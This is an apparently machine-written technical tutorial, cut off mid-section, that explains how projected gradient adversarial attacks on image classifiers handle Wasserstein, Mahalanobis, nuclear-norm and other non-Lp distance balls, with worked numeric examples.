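# Projected gradient attacks under distances other than Lp norms

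## How projected gradient attacks work, and what Lp norms make easy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding that barely visible changes to a picture could change an image classifier's prediction. In one set of their examples, AlexNet, then a leading network, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Many of the altered inputs also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

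A projected gradient descent (PGD) attack is the most common way to search for such inputs. It alternates between a step that raises the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, and a projection, which pulls the input back to within an allowed distance of the original. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss.) Most work measures the distance with one of the Lp norms, a family that includes ordinary Euclidean distance, and the common ones have a short procedure for the projection. Other distances have no such procedure, so researchers have had to design the projection, approximate it or do without it. These distances include how much brightness must move, and how far, to turn one image into another, and the gap between a neural network's internal responses to two pictures.

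### Two ways to pose the problem

Let x be the original input, y its correct label, f the model and x′ the altered input. For images, each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. The attacker picks a distance d and a budget ε, and tries to solve

maximise loss(f(x′), y) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ,

where n is the number of pixel values. The distance, the budget and any validity constraints such as the pixel range together make up the threat model. An input that satisfies all of them is feasible. The inputs at most ε away from x form the distance ball, and those exactly ε away form the distance sphere. Neither has to be round: the ball of the L-infinity norm is a cube.

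The twin problem swaps the goal and the constraint:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f misclassifying x′ and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

Szegedy and colleagues posed the attack this way, with a wrong label chosen in advance. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) calls the smallest distance that causes an error the robustness radius. The exact radius also determines whether an error exists at each budget ε, since one exists whenever ε is at least as large as the radius. PGD works on the first problem.

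Practical attacks on neural networks aren't guaranteed to solve either problem, because the loss has many separate peaks as the input varies. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that a model is robust. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that an attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, and that the bound is useless if the attack is weak. Their example was defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their stronger attacks succeeded against it on every image they tried.

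### One iteration, step by step

The perturbation δ = x′ − x has Lp norm (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel. L0, the number of pixels changed, is named the same way but is not a true norm.

Each iteration begins by computing the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input, which takes one backpropagation pass through the network. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) explain in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that raw gradients at ordinary examples are usually too small to make progress. Attackers therefore fix a step size α and take the steepest step, which is the move of norm at most α that most increases a linear approximation of the loss. In the L-infinity norm this step is α·sign(g), which moves every pixel by α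 in whichever direction increases the approximation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived this rule in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and used it as a complete one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. In the L2 norm the steepest step is α·g/‖g‖₂, and in L1 it changes only the pixel with the largest gradient, by α.

The step may leave the ball, and the projection repairs that. The exact projection of a point w is

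proj(w) = the z in the ball that minimises ‖w − z‖₂².

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) uses this definition for balls of any kind. The threat model's distance determines which points belong to the ball, while Euclidean distance determines which of them is nearest to the point being projected. Projection leaves a point inside the ball unchanged and moves a point outside it to the boundary.

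For L-infinity the exact projection clips each coordinate separately:

δᵢ → min(max(δᵢ, −ε), ε).

For L2 it shrinks the whole perturbation if it is too long:

δ → ε·δ / max(ε, ‖δ‖₂).

The L1 projection reduces the size of every change by the same amount, stopping at zero, so that the total comes down to ε. Finding that amount requires sorting the changes by size.

Suppose a grey image has three pixels, x = (0.50, 0.90, 0.20), with ε = 0.12 and α = 0.07. Earlier iterations have produced δ = (0.02, 0.08, −0.04), and the gradient at x + δ is g = (3, 2, −6), whose Euclidean length is 7.

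Under L-infinity the step is (0.07, 0.07, −0.07), which brings the perturbation to (0.09, 0.15, −0.11). Only the second entry exceeds the budget of 0.12, and clipping it gives (0.09, 0.12, −0.11). The image is now (0.59, 1.02, 0.09). Its second pixel is brighter than white, so we clip it to the maximum pixel value of 1.00. The perturbation becomes (0.09, 0.10, −0.11), which is still within the budget.

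Under L2, the step is 0.07·g/7 = (0.03, 0.02, −0.06), and the perturbation becomes (0.05, 0.10, −0.10), with length 0.15. The projection multiplies it by 0.12/0.15 = 0.8, giving (0.04, 0.08, −0.08). The image is then (0.54, 0.98, 0.12), which needs no further correction.

### Repeating the iteration

A full attack runs from a few to several hundred of these iterations. It often starts from a random point in the ball. *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020), a software library of attacks, does this for L-infinity by adding uniform noise between −ε and ε to each pixel before computing the first gradient.

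Three image datasets recur in the experiments. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes. ImageNet contains much larger photographs, usually sorted into 1,000 classes.

Adversarial training uses attacks to defend a model, by running an attack on each training example and updating the model on the altered version. The aim is to find the model weights that minimise the highest loss an attacker can reach inside the ball.

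In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made PGD the standard attack for both purposes. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and the runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This evidence comes entirely from L-infinity balls, where the projection is exact and takes negligible computation, so it does not automatically apply to a ball whose projection is approximate.

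Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs a model still classifies correctly under attack. Older results show how much this measurement depends on the effort put into the attack. One adversarially trained MNIST network, at ε = 0.3, scored 93.2% against 40 attack iterations from one start and 89.3% against 100 iterations from 20 starts. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, one network scored 56.1% against the one-step attack and 45.8% against 20 iterations of PGD.

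### Four conveniences of Lp norms

Lp balls with p of at least 1 are convex, which means the straight line between any two points in the ball stays inside it. Convexity guarantees that every point outside the ball has exactly one nearest point in it, and that a search for that point can't get stuck at one that is only locally nearest. L0 balls are not convex in general. If one perturbation changes only the first pixel and another changes only the second, each has an L0 size of 1, but their average changes both pixels and has a size of 2.

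The second convenience is that the projection has a closed form, meaning that a formula or a short fixed procedure computes it without an iterative search. An attack projects every image at every iteration, and adversarial training repeats this over the whole training set many times. Most of these experiments would be impractical if each projection took even a second.

Lp norms also scale in proportion to the perturbation, so doubling δ doubles ‖δ‖. If a perturbation is over budget, the attacker can therefore measure its norm once and multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖ to land exactly on the sphere. This is radial projection, which moves the point straight toward the original input. It matches the exact projection for L2 but not for L-infinity. In the three-pixel example, it would have turned (0.09, 0.15, −0.11) into (0.072, 0.12, −0.088), shrinking two pixels that were already within budget. The resulting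 point is feasible but loses some of the attack's progress.

Clipping to the pixel range never increases an Lp distance. The original pixel lies in [0, 1], so moving an out-of-range value to the edge of that interval brings it closer to the original, and no Lp norm can rise when every |δᵢ| stays the same or falls. Clipping after the projection therefore always gives a feasible image. For L-infinity, the two clips together give the exact projection onto both constraints. For L2, projecting and then clipping gives a feasible point that need not be the nearest one, and L1 combined with the pixel range needs its own projection.

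### Why researchers looked past Lp

A good argument for using L-infinity at small budgets comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who observed that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer, so a classifier has no good reason to react to changes below that precision. They fooled GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with ε = 0.007, about the size of the smallest bit. The argument weakens as the budget grows. Mądry and colleagues note that once ε passes 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can be expected to label correctly.

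A deeper problem is that Lp norms compare images pixel by pixel, ignoring where the pixels are. In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) describe the norms as convenient to compute but a poor proxy for how similar images look to people. Carlini and Wagner, who built their attacks on Lp norms, had already acknowledged that no distance matches human perception perfectly.

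Wong and colleagues illustrate the mismatch by altering a six-pixel image in two ways, shifting it one pixel to the right and making every pixel greyer. Their alternative to Lp is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of pixel mass (brightness), weighted by how far it moves, that must be moved to turn one image into the other. The shift is small in Wasserstein distance because the mass travels only one pixel, but as large as possible in L-infinity because pixels flip between black and white. The greying is small in L-infinity but large in Wasserstein distance because mass has to cross half the image.

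A single row of pixels with values (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) shows the reversal, if transport distance is the share of the mass that moves times the number of pixels it travels. Shifting the row gives (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), with an L-infinity distance of 1 and a transport distance of 1. Greying it to (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) gives an L-infinity distance of 0.4, but 40% of the mass has moved three pixels, so the transport distance is 1.2. A fainter greying would be smaller than the shift on both measures, but greying still moves the row three times as far in transport distance per unit of L-infinity change.

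The choice of ball matters for defenders too, since robustness inside one ball is weak evidence of robustness inside another. Maini and colleagues tested an MNIST network they had trained against L-infinity attacks. Its accuracy was 90.3% within an L-infinity budget of 0.3, but 13.6% within an L2 budget of 2 and 4.2% within an L1 budget of 10. Attackers can exploit such gaps by mixing norms. In *Multiple Perturbation Attack*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2022) choose a norm for each pixel. Even this modest departure from a single norm required a custom projection, which groups the pixels by norm and projects each group within its own budget.

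### What the other distances lose

Besides Wasserstein distance, three other kinds of distance come up repeatedly. LPIPS is a perceptual distance that compares a neural network's internal activations on two images. Matrix norms treat the perturbation as a matrix and measure its singular values, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches space in different directions. Discrete distances count changes, such as altered pixels or edits to a text. The table shows which of the four conveniences each one keeps.

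| Distance | Convex ball | Closed-form projection | Grows in proportion to the perturbation | Clipping to the pixel range is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | Kept | Lost | Kept if moving cost is a true distance between pixels, otherwise lost | Lost |
| LPIPS | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Matrix norms (spectral, nuclear) | Kept | Only after a singular value decomposition | Kept | Lost |
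| Discrete distances | Lost | Only in simple cases, such as pixel counts | Lost | Kept for pixel counts; no meaning for text |

The losses in the last column are the least obvious. Wasserstein distance is defined only between images with the same total mass, so clipping an over-bright pixel, which removes mass, leaves the distance from the original undefined, as Wu and colleagues point out. With matrix norms the distance remains defined, but clipping can increase it. For example, a two-by-two perturbation with rows (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) has a spectral norm, or largest singular value, of about 0.141. If the fourth pixel was already black, it cannot get darker, so clipping resets its change to zero and the spectral norm rises to about 0.162. An attack that projected onto a budget of 0.15 and then clipped would therefore produce a perturbation that exceeds the budget.

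The first column shows two kinds of difficulty. Wasserstein and matrix-norm balls are convex, so each point outside them has a single projection, and the difficulty is computing it. This takes a lot of computation for Wasserstein distance, because even measuring the distance between two images means solving an optimisation problem with n² unknowns, which is billions for an ImageNet photograph. LPIPS balls are not guaranteed to be convex, so a point outside one may have several nearest points, and a search for one of them can stop at a point that is not nearest.

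## Projecting onto convex balls: multipliers, matrix norms and changes of coordinates

When no formula exists for projecting onto a convex ball, the method of Lagrange multipliers can still find the nearest point in the ball. It replaces the distance constraint with a weighted penalty on distance, then searches for the weight at which the solution's distance from the original input equals the maximum allowed.

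### The multiplier recipe

Let w be the point that the gradient step has reached, and let c(z) measure how far a candidate z lies from the original input. It may be the distance itself or something more convenient, such as its square. The projection solves

minimise ½‖z − w‖₂² subject to c(z) ≤ b,

where b is the budget in the units of c. If w is already within budget, nothing needs doing. Otherwise, attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the distance and drop the constraint:

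minimise ½‖z − w‖₂² + λ·c(z).

Because c is convex, this problem has exactly one solution, z(λ), for each λ. The map from w to z(λ) is a proximal operator, a generalised projection that trades closeness to w against the value of c. At λ = 0 the solution is w, which exceeds the budget. A higher λ penalises distance from the original input more heavily.

The search relies on c(z(λ)) never rising as λ rises, and the proof is short. Take two prices λ₁ < λ₂ with solutions z₁ and z₂. Each solution is the best one at its own price, so

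½‖z₁ − w‖₂² + λ₁c(z₁) ≤ ½‖z₂ − w‖₂² + λ₁c(z₂),

½‖z₂ − w‖₂² + λ₂c(z₂) ≤ ½‖z₁ − w‖₂² + λ₂c(z₁).

Adding the two lines and cancelling leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(c(z₂) − c(z₁)) ≤ 0, hence c(z₂) ≤ c(z₁).

Bisection can then find λ. The attack doubles a trial λ until z(λ) is within budget, then repeatedly tests the midpoint of the interval and discards the half that can't contain the solution. Ten halvings narrow the interval about a thousandfold. The attack should return z(λ) at the upper end of the final interval, because that point is always feasible, whereas the point at the lower end is slightly over budget.

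The L1 projection already uses this method, and the multiplier is the amount by which it reduces every change. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025) use a similar method in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* to project a linear model's coefficients and one extra variable. They derive a formula for the projection when training against L2 attacks, and for L-infinity attacks they sort the coefficients and solve one equation for λ.

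Combettes and Pokutta (2021), in *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets*, knew of no dedicated projection for Lp balls with p other than 1, 2 or infinity. They chose a different iterative method instead of the multiplier method, partly because finding the right multiplier might take a lot of tuning. That is a fair concern when λ is set by hand, but the monotonicity described above means a routine search can find it. For an Lp ball, the inner problem also splits into a separate one-variable equation for each pixel. The multiplier method takes a lot of computation when the inner problem is large, as it is for the Wasserstein ball.

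### An ellipse, worked through

Put the original input at (0, 0) and let the ball be the ellipse x₁²/4 + x₂² ≤ 1, which reaches 2 units along x₁ but only 1 along x₂. A gradient step has landed at (2, 2). Take c(z) = ½(z₁²/4 + z₂²), with b = ½. Setting the derivatives of the inner problem to zero gives

z₁ = 2/(1 + λ/4) and z₂ = 2/(1 + λ).

It remains to find the λ at which z₁²/4 + z₂² equals 1.

| λ | z(λ) | z₁²/4 + z₂² |
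|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | 5 |
| 1 | (1.600, 1.000) | 1.640 |
| 2 | (1.333, 0.667) | 0.889 |
| 1.5 | (1.455, 0.800) | 1.169 |
| 1.75 | (1.391, 0.727) | 1.013 |
| 1.875 | (1.362, 0.696) | 0.948 |
| about 1.77 | (1.386, 0.721) | 1.000 |

The exact projection is therefore about (1.386, 0.721), which is 1.42 from (2, 2). Radial projection divides both coordinates by √5 and gives (0.894, 0.894), which is 1.56 away.

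If the loss equals x₁, the step raised it to 2. Exact projection reduces it to 1.386, or 69% of that value, and radial projection reduces it to 0.894, or 45%. Exact projection keeps more of the loss because it removes most of the excess along x₂, where the ellipse is narrow and most of the excess lay.

With this loss, the radial attack is only slower than the exact one. After one more step of length 1 along x₁, the exact attack reaches x₁ ≈ 1.88, while the radial attack needs three more steps to get that far. Both eventually approach (2, 0), the best point in the ellipse.

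If the loss is x₁ + x₂, the radial attack gets permanently stuck at (0.894, 0.894). The gradient points along (1, 1), so each step moves outward along that diagonal and the rescaling returns the point to where it started. The loss there is 1.79. The exact attack continues along the boundary to (1.79, 0.45), where the loss is √5, or about 2.24, so the radial attack misses 20% of the achievable increase.

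A radial attack can do worse on a more elongated ellipse. If the longest axis is r times the shortest, a radial attack on a linear loss can stall at a fraction 2r/(1 + r²) of the achievable rise, which is 80% for r = 2 and about 20% for r = 10. This bound follows from the Kantorovich inequality.

### Mahalanobis balls

Ellipses arise naturally when features have different scales or vary together. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, the Mahalanobis distance between x and x′ is

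√((x′ − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − x)).

The ellipse in the worked example is the Mahalanobis ball of radius 1 for two uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 1. Correlation between the features would tilt the ellipse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) analyses a model of Gaussian data in which adversarial vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the data's Mahalanobis distance and the attacker's L2 distance.

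In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) used Mahalanobis balls for adversarial training on data about program files, credit applicants and social-network accounts. An equal change to every feature is often unrealistic for such data. For example, an applicant's age and number of dependants tend to rise together. They proved that, for Gaussian data, a smaller Mahalanobis budget keeps the altered examples more consistent with the data.

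However, their projection is the radial one. Each iteration takes an ordinary normalised gradient step, then divides the whole perturbation by its Mahalanobis length if that exceeds the budget. On a linear loss, this attack ends up on the line through x along the gradient, as an L2 attack would, and the covariance matrix affects only how far along it. A neural network's gradient varies from point to point, so the shape of the ellipse also has some influence, but the attack can still stall as described above.

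This weakness doesn't overturn their main result, because they tested the trained models with other people's attacks. For Windows malware, these attacks modified real program files, and for PDF malware, they added, removed and swapped objects in documents. Models trained with non-uniform perturbations resisted these attacks better than those trained with ordinary L2 perturbations of the same average Euclidean size. Whether exact projection would have widened the gap is unknown.

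Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022) did implement the exact projection, in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*. They altered faces through StyleGAN, a network that generates a portrait from a list of 512 numbers. Their attack could move that list along only five directions, for pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. Each direction i had its own limit εᵢ, and these limits were the half-axes of the allowed ellipsoid. PGD ran on the five coordinates and projected after each step by bisection on λ. Each trial λ takes only a few divisions because the ellipsoid's axes line up with the coordinates.

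To project onto a tilted ellipsoid, *Algorithms for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for Certain Hamilton-Jacobi Equations* (2016) first rotates the point into coordinates aligned with the ellipsoid's axes, projects it there and rotates it back. It also replaces bisection with Newton's method, which uses the slope of the equation to choose the next λ. *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* (2016) also chooses Newton's method, because it converges quadratically, roughly doubling the number of correct digits at each step once it is close to the solution. Bisection is slower, but *Thresholding based Efficient Outlier Robust PCA* (2017) applies it to an interval that must contain the solution and proves that the result lies within any chosen error of the true projection.

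### Group norms

A group norm splits the pixels into groups, measures the change in each and adds up the results. With Euclidean length inside each group, it is

‖δ‖ = Σ ‖δ_g‖₂, summed over the groups g.

For a fixed λ, the inner problem separates by group, and its solution shortens each group's change by λ, or sets it to zero if its length is at most λ. The projection therefore computes the group lengths, projects the list of lengths onto an L1 ball, and rescales each group's change to its new length.

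For example, suppose two groups have changes (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8), with lengths 5 and 1, and the budget is 3. Subtracting λ = 2 from each length and setting negative results to zero leaves lengths of 3 and 0, so the projected changes are (1.8, 2.4) and (0, 0). Radial projection would halve both changes, so both groups would stay altered. Exact projection concentrates the attack on the groups it has changed most.

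Weights that differ between groups are easy to add, since a group with weight v shrinks by λv, but weights that differ within a group are harder to handle. *Convex Banding of the Covariance Matrix* (2014) handles a penalty of the second kind, and each group's update is a projection onto an ellipsoid with its own multiplier to find. Groups with separate budgets, such as the pixel groups of Tran and colleagues, need no shared multiplier, so projecting each group exactly gives the exact projection for the whole image.

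### Nuclear and spectral norms

A matrix norm can measure the change to one colour channel, written as a matrix W. The singular value decomposition (SVD) of W is UΣVᵀ, where U and V each have perpendicular columns of length 1 and the diagonal matrix Σ (not a covariance here) holds the singular values. The nuclear norm, or trace norm, is the sum of the singular values. In *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples*, Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2020) proposed nuclear-norm balls as threat models and found that the resulting perturbations tend to look like blur.

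The projection changes only the singular values, not U or V. When their sum exceeds the budget, it subtracts λ from each and sets any negative result to zero, with λ chosen so that the new values add up to the budget. This works because multiplying by U or V doesn't change Euclidean distances between matrices, so it is enough to project the list of singular values. For the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value, the projection clips every singular value at ε.

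The two-by-two change with rows (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2) has singular values 0.3 and 0.1, so its nuclear norm is 0.4. With a budget of 0.2, the projection subtracts 0.1 from each singular value and leaves 0.2 and 0. Both rows become (0.1, 0.1), a uniform brightening. Radial projection would give the matrix with rows (0.1, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.1), which keeps the original pattern at half strength but is further from the starting matrix.

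The decomposition accounts for most of the computation. Combettes and Pokutta put it on the order of m·n·min(m, n) operations for an m × n matrix, so doubling the side of a square image multiplies the work by eight. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 33,000 operations for a CIFAR-10 channel and 11 million for a 224 × 224 ImageNet channel. Finding only the largest singular value and its two singular vectors takes much less computation. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) gives the order of d² operations per step of power iteration for a d × d matrix, compared with d³ for the full decomposition.

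In *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method*, Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2021) cite this gap as a reason to replace PGD with an attack that needs only the singular vectors for the largest singular value. The argument is weaker for images than for the very large matrices in recommender systems. A typical ImageNet classifier uses billions of operations for a single prediction, so the full decomposition adds comparatively little arithmetic to each attack iteration, although it tends to run inefficiently on GPUs.

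*On the Convergence of Projected-Gradient Methods with Low-Rank Projections* (2019) studies a common shortcut that computes the r largest singular values, discards the rest and projects the result. A rank-r decomposition of an n × n matrix takes roughly r·n² operations in practice, according to *Weak Proximal Newton Oracles for Composite Convex Optimization* (2025). The output of the shortcut is always feasible, and comparing the next singular value with the λ computed from the first r shows whether it is also exact. If the next value is no larger than λ, the full projection would have set all the discarded values to zero anyway.

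The 2021 paper by Kazemi and colleagues defines a norm that sums the nuclear norms of separate blocks of the image, which confines the blur to chosen parts of the picture. To project onto its ball, one can decompose each block, pool all the singular values and reduce them by a common λ. Splitting a square image into a k × k grid of blocks also reduces the total computation by a factor of k.

### Changing the coordinates

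An attacker can also look for variables in which the ball has a simple shape. The attacker writes the altered input as x′ = T(θ), where T maps a list of parameters θ to an image. PGD then updates θ using gradients backpropagated through T, and clips or rescales θ to keep it within budget.

For a Mahalanobis ball, the natural change of coordinates is whitening, which multiplies the perturbation by Σ^(−1/2) and turns the ellipsoid into a sphere. In the worked example, whitening halves the first coordinate, so (2, 2) becomes (1, 2). Rescaling to length 1 gives (0.447, 0.894), and undoing the whitening gives (0.894, 0.894), which is the radial projection again.

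| Projected point | Distance from (2, 2) in original coordinates | Distance in whitened coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| (1.386, 0.721) | 1.42 | 1.32 |
| (0.894, 0.894) | 1.56 | 1.24 |

Each point is the nearest one by its own measure. *Differential Dynamic Programming for the Optimal Control Problem* (2025) shows that, in general, whitening turns the constraint into a sphere but the quantity to minimise into a weighted distance, so finding the nearest point in the original coordinates still requires searching for the multiplier.

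An attack that runs entirely in whitened coordinates is still sound, because whitening also changes the gradient step. In the original coordinates, the attack moves along Σg instead of g. For the loss x₁ + x₂, that direction is (4, 1), and the attack ends at the true maximum, (1.79, 0.45). The radial attack stalled because it combined a gradient step from the original coordinates with a projection from the whitened ones.

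The two nearest points agree whenever T is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection), because such maps preserve Euclidean distances. They also agree when T scales all coordinates by the same factor. This is why the rotation trick for tilted ellipsoids gives the exact projection, while whitening doesn't.

### Frequency coefficients

JPEG compression uses the discrete cosine transform to convert small patches of an image into frequency coefficients, then rounds the coefficients. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) based a threat model on this. The attack runs PGD on the coefficients, using a plain clip to limit the largest change to any of them, and converts the result back into pixels. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) added the rounding step, with an approximation that lets gradients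 pass through it.

The cosine transform is orthogonal in its standard scaling, so clipping its coefficients also gives the nearest feasible point in pixels, if we ignore the pixel range. JPEG also divides each coefficient by its own constant before rounding. After this division, as after whitening, rescaling would no longer give the nearest point in pixels, but clipping still does because it treats each coefficient separately. This stops being true once we include JPEG's rounding or its colour conversion, which mixes red, green and blue in a way that isn't orthogonal.

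### Displacements and colour maps

Some attacks move pixels instead of changing their values directly. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced StAdv, which gives every pixel a small displacement and reads its new value from the displaced position in the original image, blending the four surrounding pixels if the position falls between them. The first version had no budget or projection. It minimised the classification objective plus a penalty on neighbouring pixels that moved differently. It fooled two CIFAR-10 networks on about 99% of attempts, but without a fixed budget, this success rate can't give adversarial accuracy at a chosen ε.

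Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) added the missing bound in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they capped each displacement at 1.6 pixels and ran PGD on the displacements. They used the same approach for rotations of up to 7.5 degrees and shifts of up to 3.2 pixels, where the attack has only one or two parameters to clip.

Here the nearest feasible point in parameters can be far from the nearest in pixels. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.2, its left neighbour 0.8, its right neighbour 0.3 and the pixel beyond that 0.8. A displacement of two pixels to the right gives it a brightness of 0.8. If the budget is one pixel, clipping the displacement to 1 lowers the brightness to 0.3. But a displacement of one pixel to the left is within budget and also gives 0.8, so the nearest feasible image keeps the brightness unchanged. The clip is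 still the correct projection for an attack that steps in displacements, but the attack may miss good images on the other side of the ball.

The maximisation can be hard even when the projection is easy. In their elastic attack, Kang and colleagues clipped a displacement field and then smoothed it with a Gaussian blur, which guarantees smooth movement without a penalty term. In evaluation they ran this attack for 100 iterations and the others for 50, and said they were not confident that even 100 iterations fully solved the optimisation problem.

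ReColorAdv applies the same idea to colour. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, alter an image with a single function that maps each colour to a new one, so all pixels of the same colour change in the same way. The parameters are the new colours at the points of a three-dimensional grid, and the attack averages the nearest eight grid points, weighted by proximity, for colours in between. Each pixel's change is therefore an average of changes at grid points, so clipping those changes bounds the change at every pixel. A limit on how differently neighbouring grid points may change proved harder to enforce, because it constrains several parameters jointly. Laidlaw and Feizi replaced it with a penalty, which encourages smooth colour changes but doesn't guarantee them.

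The choice of coordinates also had a large effect on their results. They ran the attack in red-green-blue values and in CIELUV, a colour system in which equal distances look roughly equally different to people, and set the budgets so that the total amounts of change were similar. In 2019, a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, had an accuracy of 81.3% under the red-green-blue attack and 59.2% under the CIELUV attack. Both attacks clip their parameters exactly, so the gap comes from the different sets of images that the two budgets allow and from how well PGD searches them.

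## Approximate projection onto the Wasserstein ball

For the Wasserstein ball, the inner problem of the multiplier recipe covers every way of moving brightness between pairs of pixels. In 2019, Wong and colleagues made the projection fast enough for an attack by solving a smoothed version of it with an algorithm they called projected Sinkhorn.

### Distance as the cost of a transport plan

Divide an image x by its total brightness, so that its n pixel values add up to 1. A transport plan from x to another normalised image y is an n × n table Π of non-negative numbers, in which Πᵢⱼ is the mass that moves from pixel i to pixel j. Mass that stays where it is appears on the diagonal. A cost matrix C gives the cost Cᵢⱼ of moving one unit of mass from i to j. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

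d(x, y) = min Σ CᵢⱼΠᵢⱼ over Π ≥ 0, subject to Π1 = x and Πᵀ1 = y.

Here 1 is a vector of ones, so the row sums of the plan Π must equal x and the column sums must equal y. The cost and the constraints are linear in Π, so this is a linear program.

Take a row of three pixels with x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and y = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and let the cost be the number of pixels travelled. One of the cheapest plans is:

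| | To pixel 1 | To pixel 2 | To pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From pixel 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| From pixel 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| From pixel 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The optimal plan moves 0.1 of the mass by one pixel and 0.2 by two, so the distance is 0.5. A less efficient plan, in which every pixel sends out its mass in the proportions 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, also turns x into y because its columns still sum to y, but its total mass times distance is 0.94.

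For a single row of pixels, the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the running totals of x and y. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) uses this formula to explain its defence. The running totals of x are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and those of y are 0.2, 0.6 and 1, so the differences are 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and the distance is 0.5. Two-dimensional images have no such formula.

In their main experiments, Wong and colleagues set the cost to the Euclidean distance between pixel positions. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 then allows 10% of the mass to move one pixel, or 5% to move two.

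"Wasserstein distance" can also refer to a distance between whole data distributions, where mass moves from one image to another. The attacker can then use more of a shared budget on some images than on others. Attacks of this kind appear in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023), by Bai, He and colleagues, and in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025).

### The projection problem

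Let w be the normalised image after a gradient step. Its projection is the z that solves

minimise ½‖w − z‖₂² over z and Π ≥ 0, subject to Π1 = x, Πᵀ1 = z and Σ CᵢⱼΠᵢⱼ ≤ ε.

The unknowns in the projection include the whole transport plan, which has 614,656 entries for a 784-pixel MNIST image. A general-purpose quadratic solver could handle one such problem, but the MNIST attack ran for up to 200 iterations per image, so attacking 10,000 images could require two million projections.

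### Adding entropy

In 2013, Cuturi had shown that a small entropy term makes Wasserstein distances much faster to approximate, because a simple procedure called the Sinkhorn iteration can then find the plan. Wong and colleagues added the same term to the projection:

minimise ½‖w − z‖₂² + γ Σ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ, with the same constraints.

(They write the weight γ as 1/λ.) The new term is lowest when a plan spreads mass widely. Among all plans from x to y in the three-pixel example, it is lowest for the wasteful one with a transport cost of 0.94. A large γ therefore blurs the image. At γ = 1 and γ = 0.1, and in almost all trials at γ = 0.01, the image was too blurred for the attack to find any adversarial examples. The main experiments used γ = 1/1000 for MNIST and γ = 1/3000 for CIFAR-10.

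The benefit appears when we attach multipliers to the constraints. Let αᵢ be the multiplier for row i, βⱼ the one for column j and ψ ≥ 0 the one for the cost limit. After dividing the objective by γ, the Lagrangian is

(1/2γ)‖w − z‖₂² + Σ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ + ψ(Σ CᵢⱼΠᵢⱼ − ε) + αᵀ(x − Π1) + βᵀ(z − Πᵀ1).

Setting its derivatives with respect to Π and z to zero gives

Πᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ) · exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) · exp(βⱼ) and zⱼ = wⱼ − γβⱼ.

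Without the entropy term, the Lagrangian would be linear in Π and would give no such formula. Substituting both expressions back in leaves the dual problem:

maximise −(γ/2)‖β‖₂² − ψε + αᵀx + βᵀw − Σ exp(αᵢ) exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) exp(βⱼ).

For an MNIST image, the dual has 2 × 784 + 1 = 1,569 unknowns instead of more than 600,000. It is also concave, so an algorithm can update one group of variables at a time without getting stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one.

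### The three updates

Projected Sinkhorn cycles through α, β and ψ. Write Kᵢⱼ for exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1), which is small for expensive moves.

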